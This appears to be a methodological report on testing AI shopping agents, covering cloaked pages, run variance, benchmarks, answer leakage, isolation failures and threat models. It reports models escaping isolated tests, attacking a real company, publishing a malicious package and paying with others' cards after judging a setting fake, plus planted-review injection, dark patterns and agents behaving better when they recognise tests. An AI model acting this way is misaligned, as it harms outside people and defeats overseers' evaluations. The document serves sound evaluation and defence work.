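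Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the Chrome copies, *g* is the agent's copy, and *d* measures the difference between two texts, from 0 to 1, by comparing their five-word sequences. Suppose two Chrome copies of the kettle page differ by 0.10 because the shop rotates its recommendations. If the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.12, the excess is 0.02, below the study's threshold of 0.05. If it differs by 0.40, the excess is 0.30, which needs an explanation. A second measure caught added text. With thresholds set from a third Chrome fetch, the method wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of sites and detected 97 percent of the differences the researchers planted on test pages.

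Requests sent under the name ChatGPT-User received the same page on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. Online shops refused AI fetchers about 29 percent of the time and altered pages for AI names about 7.5 percent of the time, both above average. Refusals were hard to predict from site policies, since 88 percent of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose published instructions for bots did not exclude them.

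Many of these requests seem to have been refused because they came from an imitation. Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends requests from addresses the company publishes, retrieved 77 percent of the 180 pages that the researchers' copy had been refused. An evaluator who only copies an agent's name may therefore record failures that the agent's users would never encounter. Evaluators should send test requests through the same servers and software as the deployed product.

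Altered pages were rarer, and sites altered them almost as often for an unknown bot (2.9 percent of sites) as for the AI names (3.2 to 4.6 percent). Chen and colleagues had six models answer questions from both versions of a page. When the agent's copy was missing text, the share of pages with materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than ordinary variation would explain. One major news publisher included a bank's sponsored text in the page it gave AI agents, but not in the copies for browsers or Google's crawler.

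The study has important gaps for shopping agents. It skipped login, basket and search pages, and it compared only text, so it would miss a changed product photo or a price shown only as an image. It also did not vary the visitor's behaviour over time. An agent that drives an ordinary browser may not declare a special name, but Kang and colleagues could still identify such agents from their traffic and behaviour. The results do not show whether shops quote agents different prices at the checkout.

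### Averaging out what is random

A language model normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much it favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero it should always choose the top one. Even this doesn't guarantee repeatable runs, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks in twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the score from one pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one agent's score still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

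Temperature zero can also make an agent perform worse. One of the coding agents solved 31 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20 percent at zero. Unless users will run the agent at zero, the evaluator should keep the normal setting and repeat the runs.

The pages also add randomness. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made cosmetic changes to desktop environments. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61 to 56 percent. The drop for GPT-5 was smaller and not statistically significant, and Kimi's share barely changed. A rotating advertisement could plausibly have a similar effect on the shopping agent.

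Load failures may be too rare for evaluators to learn much about them by just repeating a test. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) causes them deliberately with a program that sits between the agent and the website. On any visit the evaluator chooses, the program can delay a page, return a server error or hold back the scripts that make buttons work. Adding such faults to three existing web benchmarks significantly lowered success rates. The researchers wanted agents to refresh the page, as a person would.

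Many evaluators instead restart a run after a browser error. *Fara-7B* (2025), a report on a small computer-use model, describes restarting with a fresh session, and averaging three runs because results on live sites varied so much. Restarting makes sense when the evaluator's own equipment failed, but if the shop's site failed, users will run into the same problem. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of runs when pages load, and never when they don't, will succeed for users only 76 percent of the time if loading fails in one run out of twenty.

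### More runs or more sites

The evaluator cannot learn about untested shops by repeating the test on the same ones. Each shop has its own rules, such as a minimum order or a basket that empties after fifteen minutes, and success can vary widely between sites. Akkil and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35 percent on Booking.com.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. They apply it to tasks and repeated attempts, but it works in the same way for sites and runs. If an evaluator draws *m* sites at random and makes *n* independent runs at each, the variance of the average success rate is

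Var = *B* / *m* + *W* / (*m* × *n*)

*B* is the variance between sites, which measures how much their true success rates differ. *W* is the average variance within a site, which measures how much results differ from run to run. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

Take *B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.12. These values would arise if the shopping agent always succeeded at half of all shops and succeeded 60 percent of the time at the rest, for an average of 80 percent. With a budget of 200 runs, the evaluator could choose either of these designs:

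20 sites, 10 runs each: √(0.04/20 + 0.12/200) = √0.0026 = 5.1 percentage points

100 sites, 2 runs each: √(0.04/100 + 0.12/200) = √0.0010 = 3.2 percentage points

Both designs use 200 runs, so the second term is the same in both and the gain comes entirely from the first. With 20 sites, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 4.5 points.

A common mistake is to treat all 200 runs as if each came from a different site, which here would give a standard error of 2.8 points whatever the design. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but ignoring the grouping gave 2.5. The evaluator can calculate the standard error from the average for each site, by dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of sites, without estimating *B* and *W* separately.

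Adding a site takes more work than adding a run because each new site may need an account and a delivery address. If adding a site takes as much work as *c* runs, the best number of runs per site is √(*c* × *W*/*B*). For *c* = 12, this gives six. Eighty sites with six runs each would then take about as much work as 100 sites with two runs each, and would reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.7 points.

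The right formula also depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the twenty named shops, and the test includes all of them, the choice of shops adds no uncertainty. The first term disappears, and the standard error of the twenty-site design falls to 2.4 points. Suppose the agent succeeds in 85 percent of runs and the variances are as above. For the named shops, this result is about two standard errors above 80 percent, which is fair support for a claim of "at least 80 percent". For shops in general, it is only one standard error above, which is weak support. If the selection of shops favours easy ones, more runs will not correct that bias.

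Future redesigns are harder to sample. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12 percent of a sample of tasks on real websites expired within a year. At a steady rate, about 4 percent would expire in the four months covered by the shopping agent's claim. *TimeWarp* tests agents on past versions of websites, which gives some idea of how agents cope with an unfamiliar layout, but old designs may be a poor guide to new ones, especially if shops start designing pages with agents in mind.

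### The chance of succeeding every time

An agent with an average success rate of 80 percent could be one that always succeeds on four tasks in five, or one that sometimes fails unpredictably on every task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^*k* (pronounced "pass hat *k*") to distinguish these cases. It is the chance that all *k* independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds.

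If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^*k* for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose the kettle order succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate for *k* = 3 is 47 percent. Simply cubing 0.8 gives 51 percent, and Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut is too high on average.

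The evaluator has to calculate, for each task, the chance of succeeding in every run, and only then average across tasks. In Yao and colleagues' retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of single runs, and it succeeded in all eight runs on about 25 percent of tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power would have given 2 percent. The actual figure was much higher because the model was reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others.

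For the same reason, pass^*k* describes a user who repeats one purchase, not one who makes many different purchases. In the example with two types of shop, three orders from one randomly chosen shop have a 61 percent chance of all succeeding. If the user chooses a new shop at random for each order, the chance is 51 percent.

Newer agents still show a wide gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran three models three times each on 187 tasks in a simulated shop. The table shows results for their agent without added memory or skills, and for two of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

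| Model and test | Runs counted (*k*) | Average success | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shopping (Hajimiri and colleagues) | 3 | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, shopping (Hajimiri and colleagues) | 3 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shopping (Hajimiri and colleagues) | 3 | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |
| Devstral-2, coding (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
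| DeepSWE-preview, coding (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6-27B solved the same share of shopping tasks at least once, but Gemini was more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded every time on only 60 percent of the tasks it solved at least once. The shopping and coding rows are not directly comparable, because succeeding every time gets harder as *k* grows. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that, over ten runs, an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of desktop tasks at least once and 36 percent every time.

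Stronger models may narrow the gap between solving a case at least once and solving it every time. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker and a stronger model at finding the causes of faults in computer systems, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36 percent with the weaker model to 7–8 percent with the stronger one. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. These were not web tasks, so live pages could still add variation that a better model cannot remove.

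All these figures depend on how independent the runs are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when runs share a hidden condition, the chance that all *k* succeed is at least as high as the average success rate to the power *k*, and often higher. Suppose a shop has a kettle in stock on 80 percent of days and the agent fails only when the kettle is out of stock. Ten runs on one day have an 80 percent chance of all succeeding, but ten runs on separate days have only an 11 percent chance if stock on each day is independent. An evaluator who makes every run in one afternoon could therefore make the agent look much more reliable than users will find it over a month.

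### When content responds to the agent

In the formal model, the transition and observation probabilities are fixed before the agent starts. A seller who watches how shopping agents behave and edits the product page in response breaks that assumption. The seller then resembles a second player in a game, with its own actions and goals, and the agent's success rate depends on what the seller has learned about the agent.

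When an attacker can choose what the agent sees, repeating a test with randomly chosen content can underestimate the risk. Suppose a dishonest seller has written ten versions of a review. Nine never mislead the agent, and the tenth does so in 30 percent of runs. A test that picks a version at random each time will measure a success rate of 3 percent, and thousands more runs will only make that estimate more precise. But once the seller discovers which version works and uses only that one, the attack will succeed 30 percent of the time.

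A random sample of shops estimates the risk at an average shop, but the seller can choose the shop where the agent is easiest to mislead, so testing more shops doesn't solve this. Instrumentation records what the agent received during the test, but the seller can change the page the next day. Paired fetches can also fail if the site recognizes the evaluator's browser or test account and sends a clean copy. Evaluators who report results on hostile reviews should therefore state who wrote the reviews, what the writers knew about the agent and how many versions they could try.

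## Choosing between live sites, copies and simulated sites

An evaluator can test the shopping agent on real websites, working replicas, saved pages, or software-generated sites. Testing on real websites shows how the agent behaves where users will send it, but real customers would also see any hostile review the evaluator plants there. On a replica, the evaluator can plant anything without exposing customers to it, but no real seller is trying to outwit the agent.

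### What each setting can show

| Setting | What stays fixed | What the test loses | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sites | Tasks, agent and rules | Repeatable pages, planted attacks and most purchases | How often the agent succeeds on these sites at this time |
| Working replicas | Pages, accounts and stock, which the evaluator can reset | Bot detection, personalized pages and changes over time | Which agent does better, and how an agent reacts to one change |
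| Saved pages | The content of each page | Any action the collectors did not record | How well an agent reads and chooses among given pages |
| Seeded simulations | Everything, including the right answer | Close resemblance to the sites people use | At which step an agent fails, and how success falls as tasks get harder |

"Seeded" means that the software builds the same shop, with the same products and prices, whenever it starts from the same settings.

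Saved copies of web pages work better for testing whether agents can answer questions than whether they can make purchases. The Mind2Web data set stored parts of real websites, and Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that an agent tested on it can only follow the path that a person recorded. If the person scrolled through a list of kettles and the agent sorts the list by price instead, the agent needs a page that nobody saved. The original BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, sends agents to the live web, where search results vary. Zhu and colleagues note that the saved version, BrowseComp-Plus, gives every agent the same checked documents.

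### Why early live scores looked too good

WebArena, released in 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a few others. Short programs check the final state, and researchers later built attack tests on it. Its weakness is that it covers few sites. WebVoyager (2024) uses the live web instead, with 643 tasks on 15 real sites such as Amazon and Booking.com. Its own agent completed 57 percent of them. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting 87 percent for Operator on the same benchmark, and Google was reporting 90.5 percent for Project Mariner.

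Xue and colleagues doubted that agents had improved so much. They built a deliberately simple search agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager. They then assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had at least two people grade every run. The search agent solved 22 percent of a sample of these tasks, and only 3 percent of the hard ones. Operator did best of six established agents, with 61 percent. Apart from Operator and one version of Claude, no newer agent did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

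The new tasks were also harder, so the drop from 87 to 61 percent does not measure how inflated the older score was. Nor does Operator's 68.6 percent on Emergence WebVoyager, a revised task set in which Akkil and colleagues replaced many of the easiest tasks. Their audit gives more direct evidence of inflation. The developers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although many were merely difficult, and reported 89 percent on the other 588. That is about 523 successes, or 81 percent of the full set if the agent would have failed all 55. The company Skyvern made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original task required five.

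Grading added to the problem, because automatic graders for WebVoyager disagreed with people in 20 to 40 percent of cases. Browser Use's developers checked by hand only the runs their grader had marked as failed or unclear, so their corrections could only raise the score. WebJudge, the grader that Xue and colleagues built, first lists what the task requires and then examines the most relevant screenshots. It agreed with people about 85 percent of the time. Because its errors partly cancelled out, the agents' success rates under WebJudge differed from those under human grading by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

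Two results for the same model on the same benchmark are still hard to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) reported a score of 42.3 percent for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web with the SeeAct harness. *WebHarbor* (2026), a paper on replica websites, reported 57.7 percent, but it used a different harness and excluded trials that a site had blocked.

Live tasks also go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues found that 47 percent of 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web were invalid or had outdated solutions. They left sites with strong bot protection out of their own set of tasks, but about 38 percent of those tasks still ran into bot detection when WebHarbor's developers tried them in 2026. Website changes had made 22 percent of WebVoyager's tasks outdated.

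### Newer replicas and simulations

WebHarbor has 3,518 tasks on replicas of 153 real websites, which took 57 contributors about five months to build. Coding agents wrote the sites, and people compared them with the originals and tried every task. A pilot showed why this checking was needed, since 13 of its 26 sites had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. About a third of the tasks require a login, and 448 involve bookings or purchases, which live benchmarks mostly avoid. The replicas only approximate interactive maps and live price displays.

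WebHarbor compares four agents' scores on replicas of the 15 WebVoyager sites with their scores on the live sites. All four scored higher on the replicas, but the gain ranged from 4.4 to 18.8 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from a replica score would not reliably give the live score. The agents ranked in the same order in both settings. This is encouraging but weak evidence that replicas preserve rankings, since two random rankings of four agents would match one time in 24.

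Training results give some further support for using replicas, since skills learned on them evidently carry over to the real web. WebHarbor-4B, a small agent trained entirely on the replicas, completed 81 percent of WebVoyager tasks and 70 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks on live sites. An agent that Yang and colleagues trained on live sites from the same starting point completed 74 and 67 percent. These results do not show that an agent's mistakes carry over in the same proportions.

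GPT-6 Astra passed 87 percent of WebHarbor's 306 test tasks according to scripted checks and 95 percent according to an AI judge. WebHarbor-4B passed 30 percent and 41.5 percent, respectively. The developers had already discarded tasks on which the two methods often disagreed, so the gap would probably be wider on an unfiltered set of tasks. Evaluators should report the grading method along with the score.

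*TimeWarp* tests how agents handle website redesigns, which evaluators using live sites can only wait for. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same across designs, so the evaluator can attribute a change in score to the design. Agents that worked from screenshots coped poorly with the changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single design.

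WebStep, a set of ten simulated sites with state logs from Chung and colleagues, is the most controlled of these benchmarks. For each task, the software generates a world with exactly one item that meets every condition. Agents' success rates were similar on easy tasks but diverged sharply as the right item became harder to find. Having exactly one right answer makes grading reliable, but it means WebStep never tests the common situation where no item meets every condition. If no quiet kettle costs less than 50 dollars, for example, the shopping agent should say so.

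| Benchmark | Setting | Sites | Tasks | Grader | A reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Working copies | 6 | 812 | Programs | 28.8%, WebHarbor-4B on 226 tasks |
| WebVoyager | Live | 15 | 643 | People or a language model | 90.6%, GPT-5 without blocked trials |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | 136 | 300 | People or WebJudge | 70.4%, WebHarbor-4B without blocked trials |
| Emergence WebVoyager | Live | 14, plus search engines | 535 | Two people per task | 68.6%, Operator |
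| TimeWarp | Working copies | 3, in six designs | 1,386 | Programs | 37.7%, Qwen-3 4B after training |
| WebHarbor | Replicas | 153 | 3,518, of which 306 form the test | Programs or an AI judge | 86.7%, GPT-6 Astra by programs |
| WebStep | Seeded simulation | 10 | 1,800 | Recorded state | 85.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Newer models have probably passed several of these scores, and differences in tasks and graders rule out comparisons between rows.

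### How to run a live test

Suppose the shopping agent's developers want to know whether a new version does better than the old one on real shops. They first write tasks that mean the same thing on any day. Akkil and colleagues replace fixed dates with dates a set number of days ahead, because booking further ahead takes more clicks through a calendar. They also change "open now" to "open at 10.00AM" and name the website where the agent must finish. The developers should also write down what counts as success and have a person check shortly before the test that each task is still possible.

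Both versions then attempt each task at about the same time, from the same country, with separate new accounts, so that a sale or a price change affects both. The developers should choose at random which version starts first, because it could buy the last kettle in stock, and repeat the whole set on other days. To avoid buying a kettle on every run, they can stop most runs at the last page before payment and test the payment step on a replica.

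Comparing two versions is simple when both attempt the same tasks. Suppose each attempts 200 tasks once. Both succeed on 150 and both fail on 25, so those 175 tasks do not help to decide between them. The new version alone succeeds on 17 and the old version alone on 8, so the new version's success rate is 4.5 percentage points higher. If the versions were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of an improvement, so the developers need more tasks.

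For every run they save the page code, screenshots, network log and time taken. Akkil and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish a video or a full set of screenshots, so that others can check the grading. The logs are needed to apply rules like these, which the developers fix before the first run:

| What the logs show | Cause | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The shop asks for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software | Site | A person solves it, and the log records the help |
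| Both versions and an ordinary browser receive a server error | Site | Run both versions again |
| The kettle sells out during the run | Site | Run both versions again with another product |
| The page opens in an ordinary browser but refuses the agent | Site, reacting to the agent | Record a block, and report the score with and without it |
| The harness crashes | Agent | Failure, with no retry |
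| The agent buys the wrong kettle | Agent | Failure, with no retry |

The first two rules and the last two follow Akkil and colleagues, who allow retries only for causes outside the agent and count bugs in its software as the agent's own failures. Rerunning both versions matters because rerunning only one would give it an extra attempt. When the claim is about users' experience, a CAPTCHA that a person had to help with counts as a failure, as a block does, unless the product asks its users to solve CAPTCHAs.

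### When the agent finds the answers

An agent that can search the web may find the test it is taking. People copy benchmark questions onto study sites, discuss them on forums and store them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data sets. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. A search may return an address connected with the benchmark, the agent may open a page containing the question or its source, or it may open a page containing both the question and the answer.

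One study tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. For one widely copied set, the agent found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On most of the sets, it correctly answered more than 95 percent of the questions whose answers it had found.

The researchers estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4 percentage points. The highest figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The agent answered 24.8 percent of them correctly overall, but 20.8 percent of those where its searches returned no suspicious address. It found explicit answers to three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may come from partial leaks, or from a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions, which the method assumes are equally hard.

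Developers now block known sources of answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the web addresses that the company blocked in two tests. The list for Humanity's Last Exam has more than fifty entries, from all of Hugging Face to individual posts on X. Another model also checked the transcripts from that test, and Anthropic marked answers as wrong when a leak was confirmed. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocked every page containing the word "browsecomp", and Opus 5 scored 90.8 percent in July 2026.

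Blocklists cannot cover sources nobody has noticed. After publishing a BrowseComp score for several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working together, Anthropic found eleven more solutions that had come from leaks. It blocked the sources and reran the eleven questions. The agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points, even though the agents could solve most of those questions without the leak.

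An old forum post is less likely to contain current prices and stock than the answer to a medical question, so the shopping agent is less likely to find answers to its tasks that way. But if the tasks come from a public benchmark, the benchmark's instructions and grading code may be online. Using private tasks reduces this risk, as does using a replica without internet access, provided the agent has no way around that restriction.

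### When a closed test is open

In 2026, several tests that were meant to be isolated turned out not to be. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests.

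Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after recognizing that the company was real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first review had missed.

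The September analysis also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model continued to take offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 and the research model explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

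These models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The set-up mistakes could still happen with a replica shop. Before each run, a script inside the test environment should try to reach outside addresses and confirm that it cannot. Fictional shops need names that nobody uses on the real web, and test accounts need payment cards that cannot pay anyone. The prompt should also list the sites the agent may use, because Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

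Evaluators can't isolate an agent from the internet when the test requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately put Mythos 5 online, and the model also took unauthorized actions there. In live tests, evaluators have to limit what the agent can do, as with the shopping agent's card limit, and have someone watch the run.

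### Why researchers plant attacks in replicas

The 15 systems that ran the PyPI package belonged to people outside the test. Similarly, customers and other people's agents would read a hostile review posted on a real shop's site, the seller could lose business, and copies might remain in search engines after the evaluator deleted it. The experiment would also be unreliable, because the shop could remove the review halfway through. On a replica, the evaluator can reset the page and run the same task with and without the review.

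A replica mainly shows what the agent does after reading text planted in a review. It does not show whether a real shop's moderators would have allowed the review, or whether the shop would have displayed it prominently enough for the agent to see. If the agent follows the text in 10 percent of replica runs but would see such a review in only one of fifty real tasks, it would follow the text in 0.2 percent of real tasks, though a determined seller would try to make the agent both see and follow it more often.

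As a compromise between live sites and replicas, a program between the agent and the website can insert the review into a real page before the agent receives it. Kara and colleagues used a similar program to cause load failures. Only the evaluator's agent sees the review, and the rest of the page is genuine. The agent's clicks still reach the real shop, so the program must also block outgoing orders and messages.

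### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may notice that a shop is fake, perhaps because it sells only forty products or because all its reviews read as if one language model wrote them. Anthropic ran into this problem when it simulated the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs of one scenario, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said it believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

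Anthropic found similar reasoning in training tasks on mock websites. Mythos 5 entered a made-up card number in one and paid with a colleague's card in another, both times because it had concluded the setting was simulated. The model used the simulation to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive actions in only about 0.025 percent of its training episodes. But a shopping agent that reasons this way in a replica could look more dangerous than it would be with real customers.

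Recognizing a test can also make an agent look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that models may recognize evaluations and behave better during them. For example, an agent that suspects a trap might ignore a planted review it would have followed on a real shopping site. An evaluator who doesn't know which effect is stronger cannot correct the score for recognition.

Reading the agent's reasoning may reveal that it suspects the site is fake, but Anthropic regrets relying in July on Claude's stated beliefs. A stronger check is to make the replica more or less convincing and see whether the agent acts differently. The evaluator can also compare ordinary purchases on the replica with live runs. If the agent usually reads six reviews before buying from a real shop but only one on the replica, it has fewer chances to encounter the planted review, and the replica probably understates how often the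 attack succeeds.

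## Describing who controls the content and what they want

A review planted to test a shopping agent represents one written by someone who wants something from the agent or its user. The evaluator has to decide who that person is before writing the review, because a reviewer, a seller and a shop's owner can each show the agent different content and learn different things from its reactions.

### How an attacker changes the average

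An ordinary test estimates the agent's average loss over the situations in the test distribution:

ordinary loss = E[*L*(A, *e*)], with *e* drawn from *D*

A is the agent, *D* is the test distribution, and *e* is one environment drawn from it, meaning a task, a site and the conditions at the time. *L* is the loss in that environment, averaged over repeated runs and counted in dollars or as the share of runs that go wrong. E is the average over environments. An adversarial test estimates a different quantity:

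worst-case loss = E[max *L*(A, *e*, *δ*) over all *δ* in *K*(*e*)], with *e* drawn from *D*

*δ* is whatever the attacker adds to the environment, such as a review. *K*(*e*), the attacker's budget, is the set of everything the attacker could add there with limited access, money and attempts. The "max" picks the addition that does the most damage. The attacker chooses after the developer has finalized the agent, so the choice can exploit that agent's weaknesses.

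Suppose kettle and jacket orders are equally common, and a dishonest reviewer has written two reviews. They mislead the agent at these rates:

| Task | Review X | Review Y |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2% | 20% |
| Jacket | 10% | 1% |

A tester who picks a review at random for each run will measure a success rate of 8.25 percent. A reviewer who has to post the same text everywhere will choose Y and succeed 10.5 percent of the time. A reviewer who can match the text to the product will use Y on kettles and X on jackets, and succeed 15 percent of the time. The formula describes this last reviewer because it takes the maximum for each product before averaging.

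The maximum also covers reviews that nobody has written yet. If the developer trains the agent to ignore Y completely, the two known reviews can achieve only 6 percent, but the reviewer may write a third for the updated agent. A test tries only some of the possible additions, so apart from sampling error, its result is a lower bound on the worst case.

Many people who write content for agents aren't trying to maximize the user's loss. A kettle seller, for example, wants to sell kettles, and the user's loss is a side effect. The formula then gives an upper limit on the harm the seller will do. For a closer estimate, the evaluator can choose the *δ* that earns the seller the most and measure the user's loss under it.

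Both formulas assume that the attacker cannot change which environments the agent meets. When a review can send the agent to another site, the distribution itself depends on the attacker's plan, *π*, which says what to place where:

worst-case loss = max over *π* of E[*L*(A, *e*, *π*(*e*))], with *e* drawn from *D*(A, *π*)

The maximum is now outside the average because one plan affects both which pages the agent visits and what it finds there. In *CAVEAT*, a study of shopping agents in simulated marketplaces, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one experiment. They moved a product that was not the best choice to a sponsored slot near the top of the search results. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought the product. Afterwards, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48.

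### A form for the threat model

The budget *K* means little unless it is stated explicitly. A threat model states it, along with what the attacker wants, knows and controls. The table describes five parties who might try to influence the shopping agent, using the same six fields for each. One of them, the service provider, could be a price-comparison service that the agent consults.

| | Reviewer | Seller | Advertiser | Site owner | Service provider |
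|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces controlled | Own reviews and ratings | Own listings, photos and prices | Advertisements in paid slots | Every page, the ranking and the checkout | Descriptions and replies of its own service |
| Knowledge of agent and safeguards | Whatever a copy of the agent reveals | The same | The same | The same, plus records of agents' visits | The same, plus the requests agents send |
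| Feedback | Whether the review stays up | Sales of each product | Clicks and sales for each advertisement | Every click | Whether the agent or user takes up the offer |
| Number of attempts | A few per account | As many edits as the shop allows | As many versions as the money covers | One per page view | One per request |
| Goal | Promote or damage a product, or obtain data | Win the sale | Win the click or the sale | Raise revenue or collect data | Win the user's custom |
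| Has to hide from | Moderators and other readers | The shop and its customers | The advertising network | Customers and regulators | The agent's developer |

These entries are starting points, which the evaluator should replace with facts and numbers. For a particular shop, the reviewer's column might list three accounts, one review of at most 300 words from each, and two weeks before a moderator reads them. The test then holds the reviewer to those limits.

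In the knowledge line, evaluators can easily understate what an attacker knows. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who first runs a copy of the agent privately and records the traffic between it and the language model. The attacker then needs only an ordinary user's account to place the finished attack on a real site. If anyone can download or subscribe to the shopping agent, the evaluator should assume that a determined reviewer has practised on it.

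The goal has to make sense for the party who holds it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever controls the form fields on a checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. A test would therefore measure nothing useful if a shop's owner tricked the agent into revealing the card number it was about to type anyway. The owner has more to gain from selling an unwanted warranty or a more expensive kettle. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that advertisers as well as site owners can build misleading elements into a page.

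Third parties who need to hide their manipulation have fewer ways to influence an agent. A moderator would probably delete a review addressed to AI assistants but leave one that merely exaggerates, so a reviewer may have to settle for the weaker text. A site owner who can recognize agents is less constrained, because they can show the misleading version of a page only to agents.

### Manipulation without instructions

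Several of these parties can get what they want without instructing the agent. The most studied method is the use of "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked warranty box. The best experiments compare two versions of the same page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) describes software that alters an existing replica shop at a chosen moment in the agent's run, and *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) changes only a chart, keeping the task, available actions and scoring the same.

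For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks with deceptive designs, each paired with a version without the deception, and archived 100 more from real websites. They ran six agents ten times on each task. On the 600 built tasks, the designs worked on agents in 60 to 79 percent of attempts and on people in 31 percent. Without the deception, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the designs were clearly the cause.

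*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap between agents and people. The researchers used a browser extension to insert deceptive designs into 55 live shopping and service websites, and tested five agents and 29 people on a set of 313 tasks. Most of the people thought the designs belonged to the sites. Agents and people both avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious designs, including fake claims of popularity, more than 85 percent of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, claims of popularity and doubtful reviews had misled agents in 60 to 94 percent of attempts. There are many ways to fake popularity, and each rate applies only to the examples one team built.

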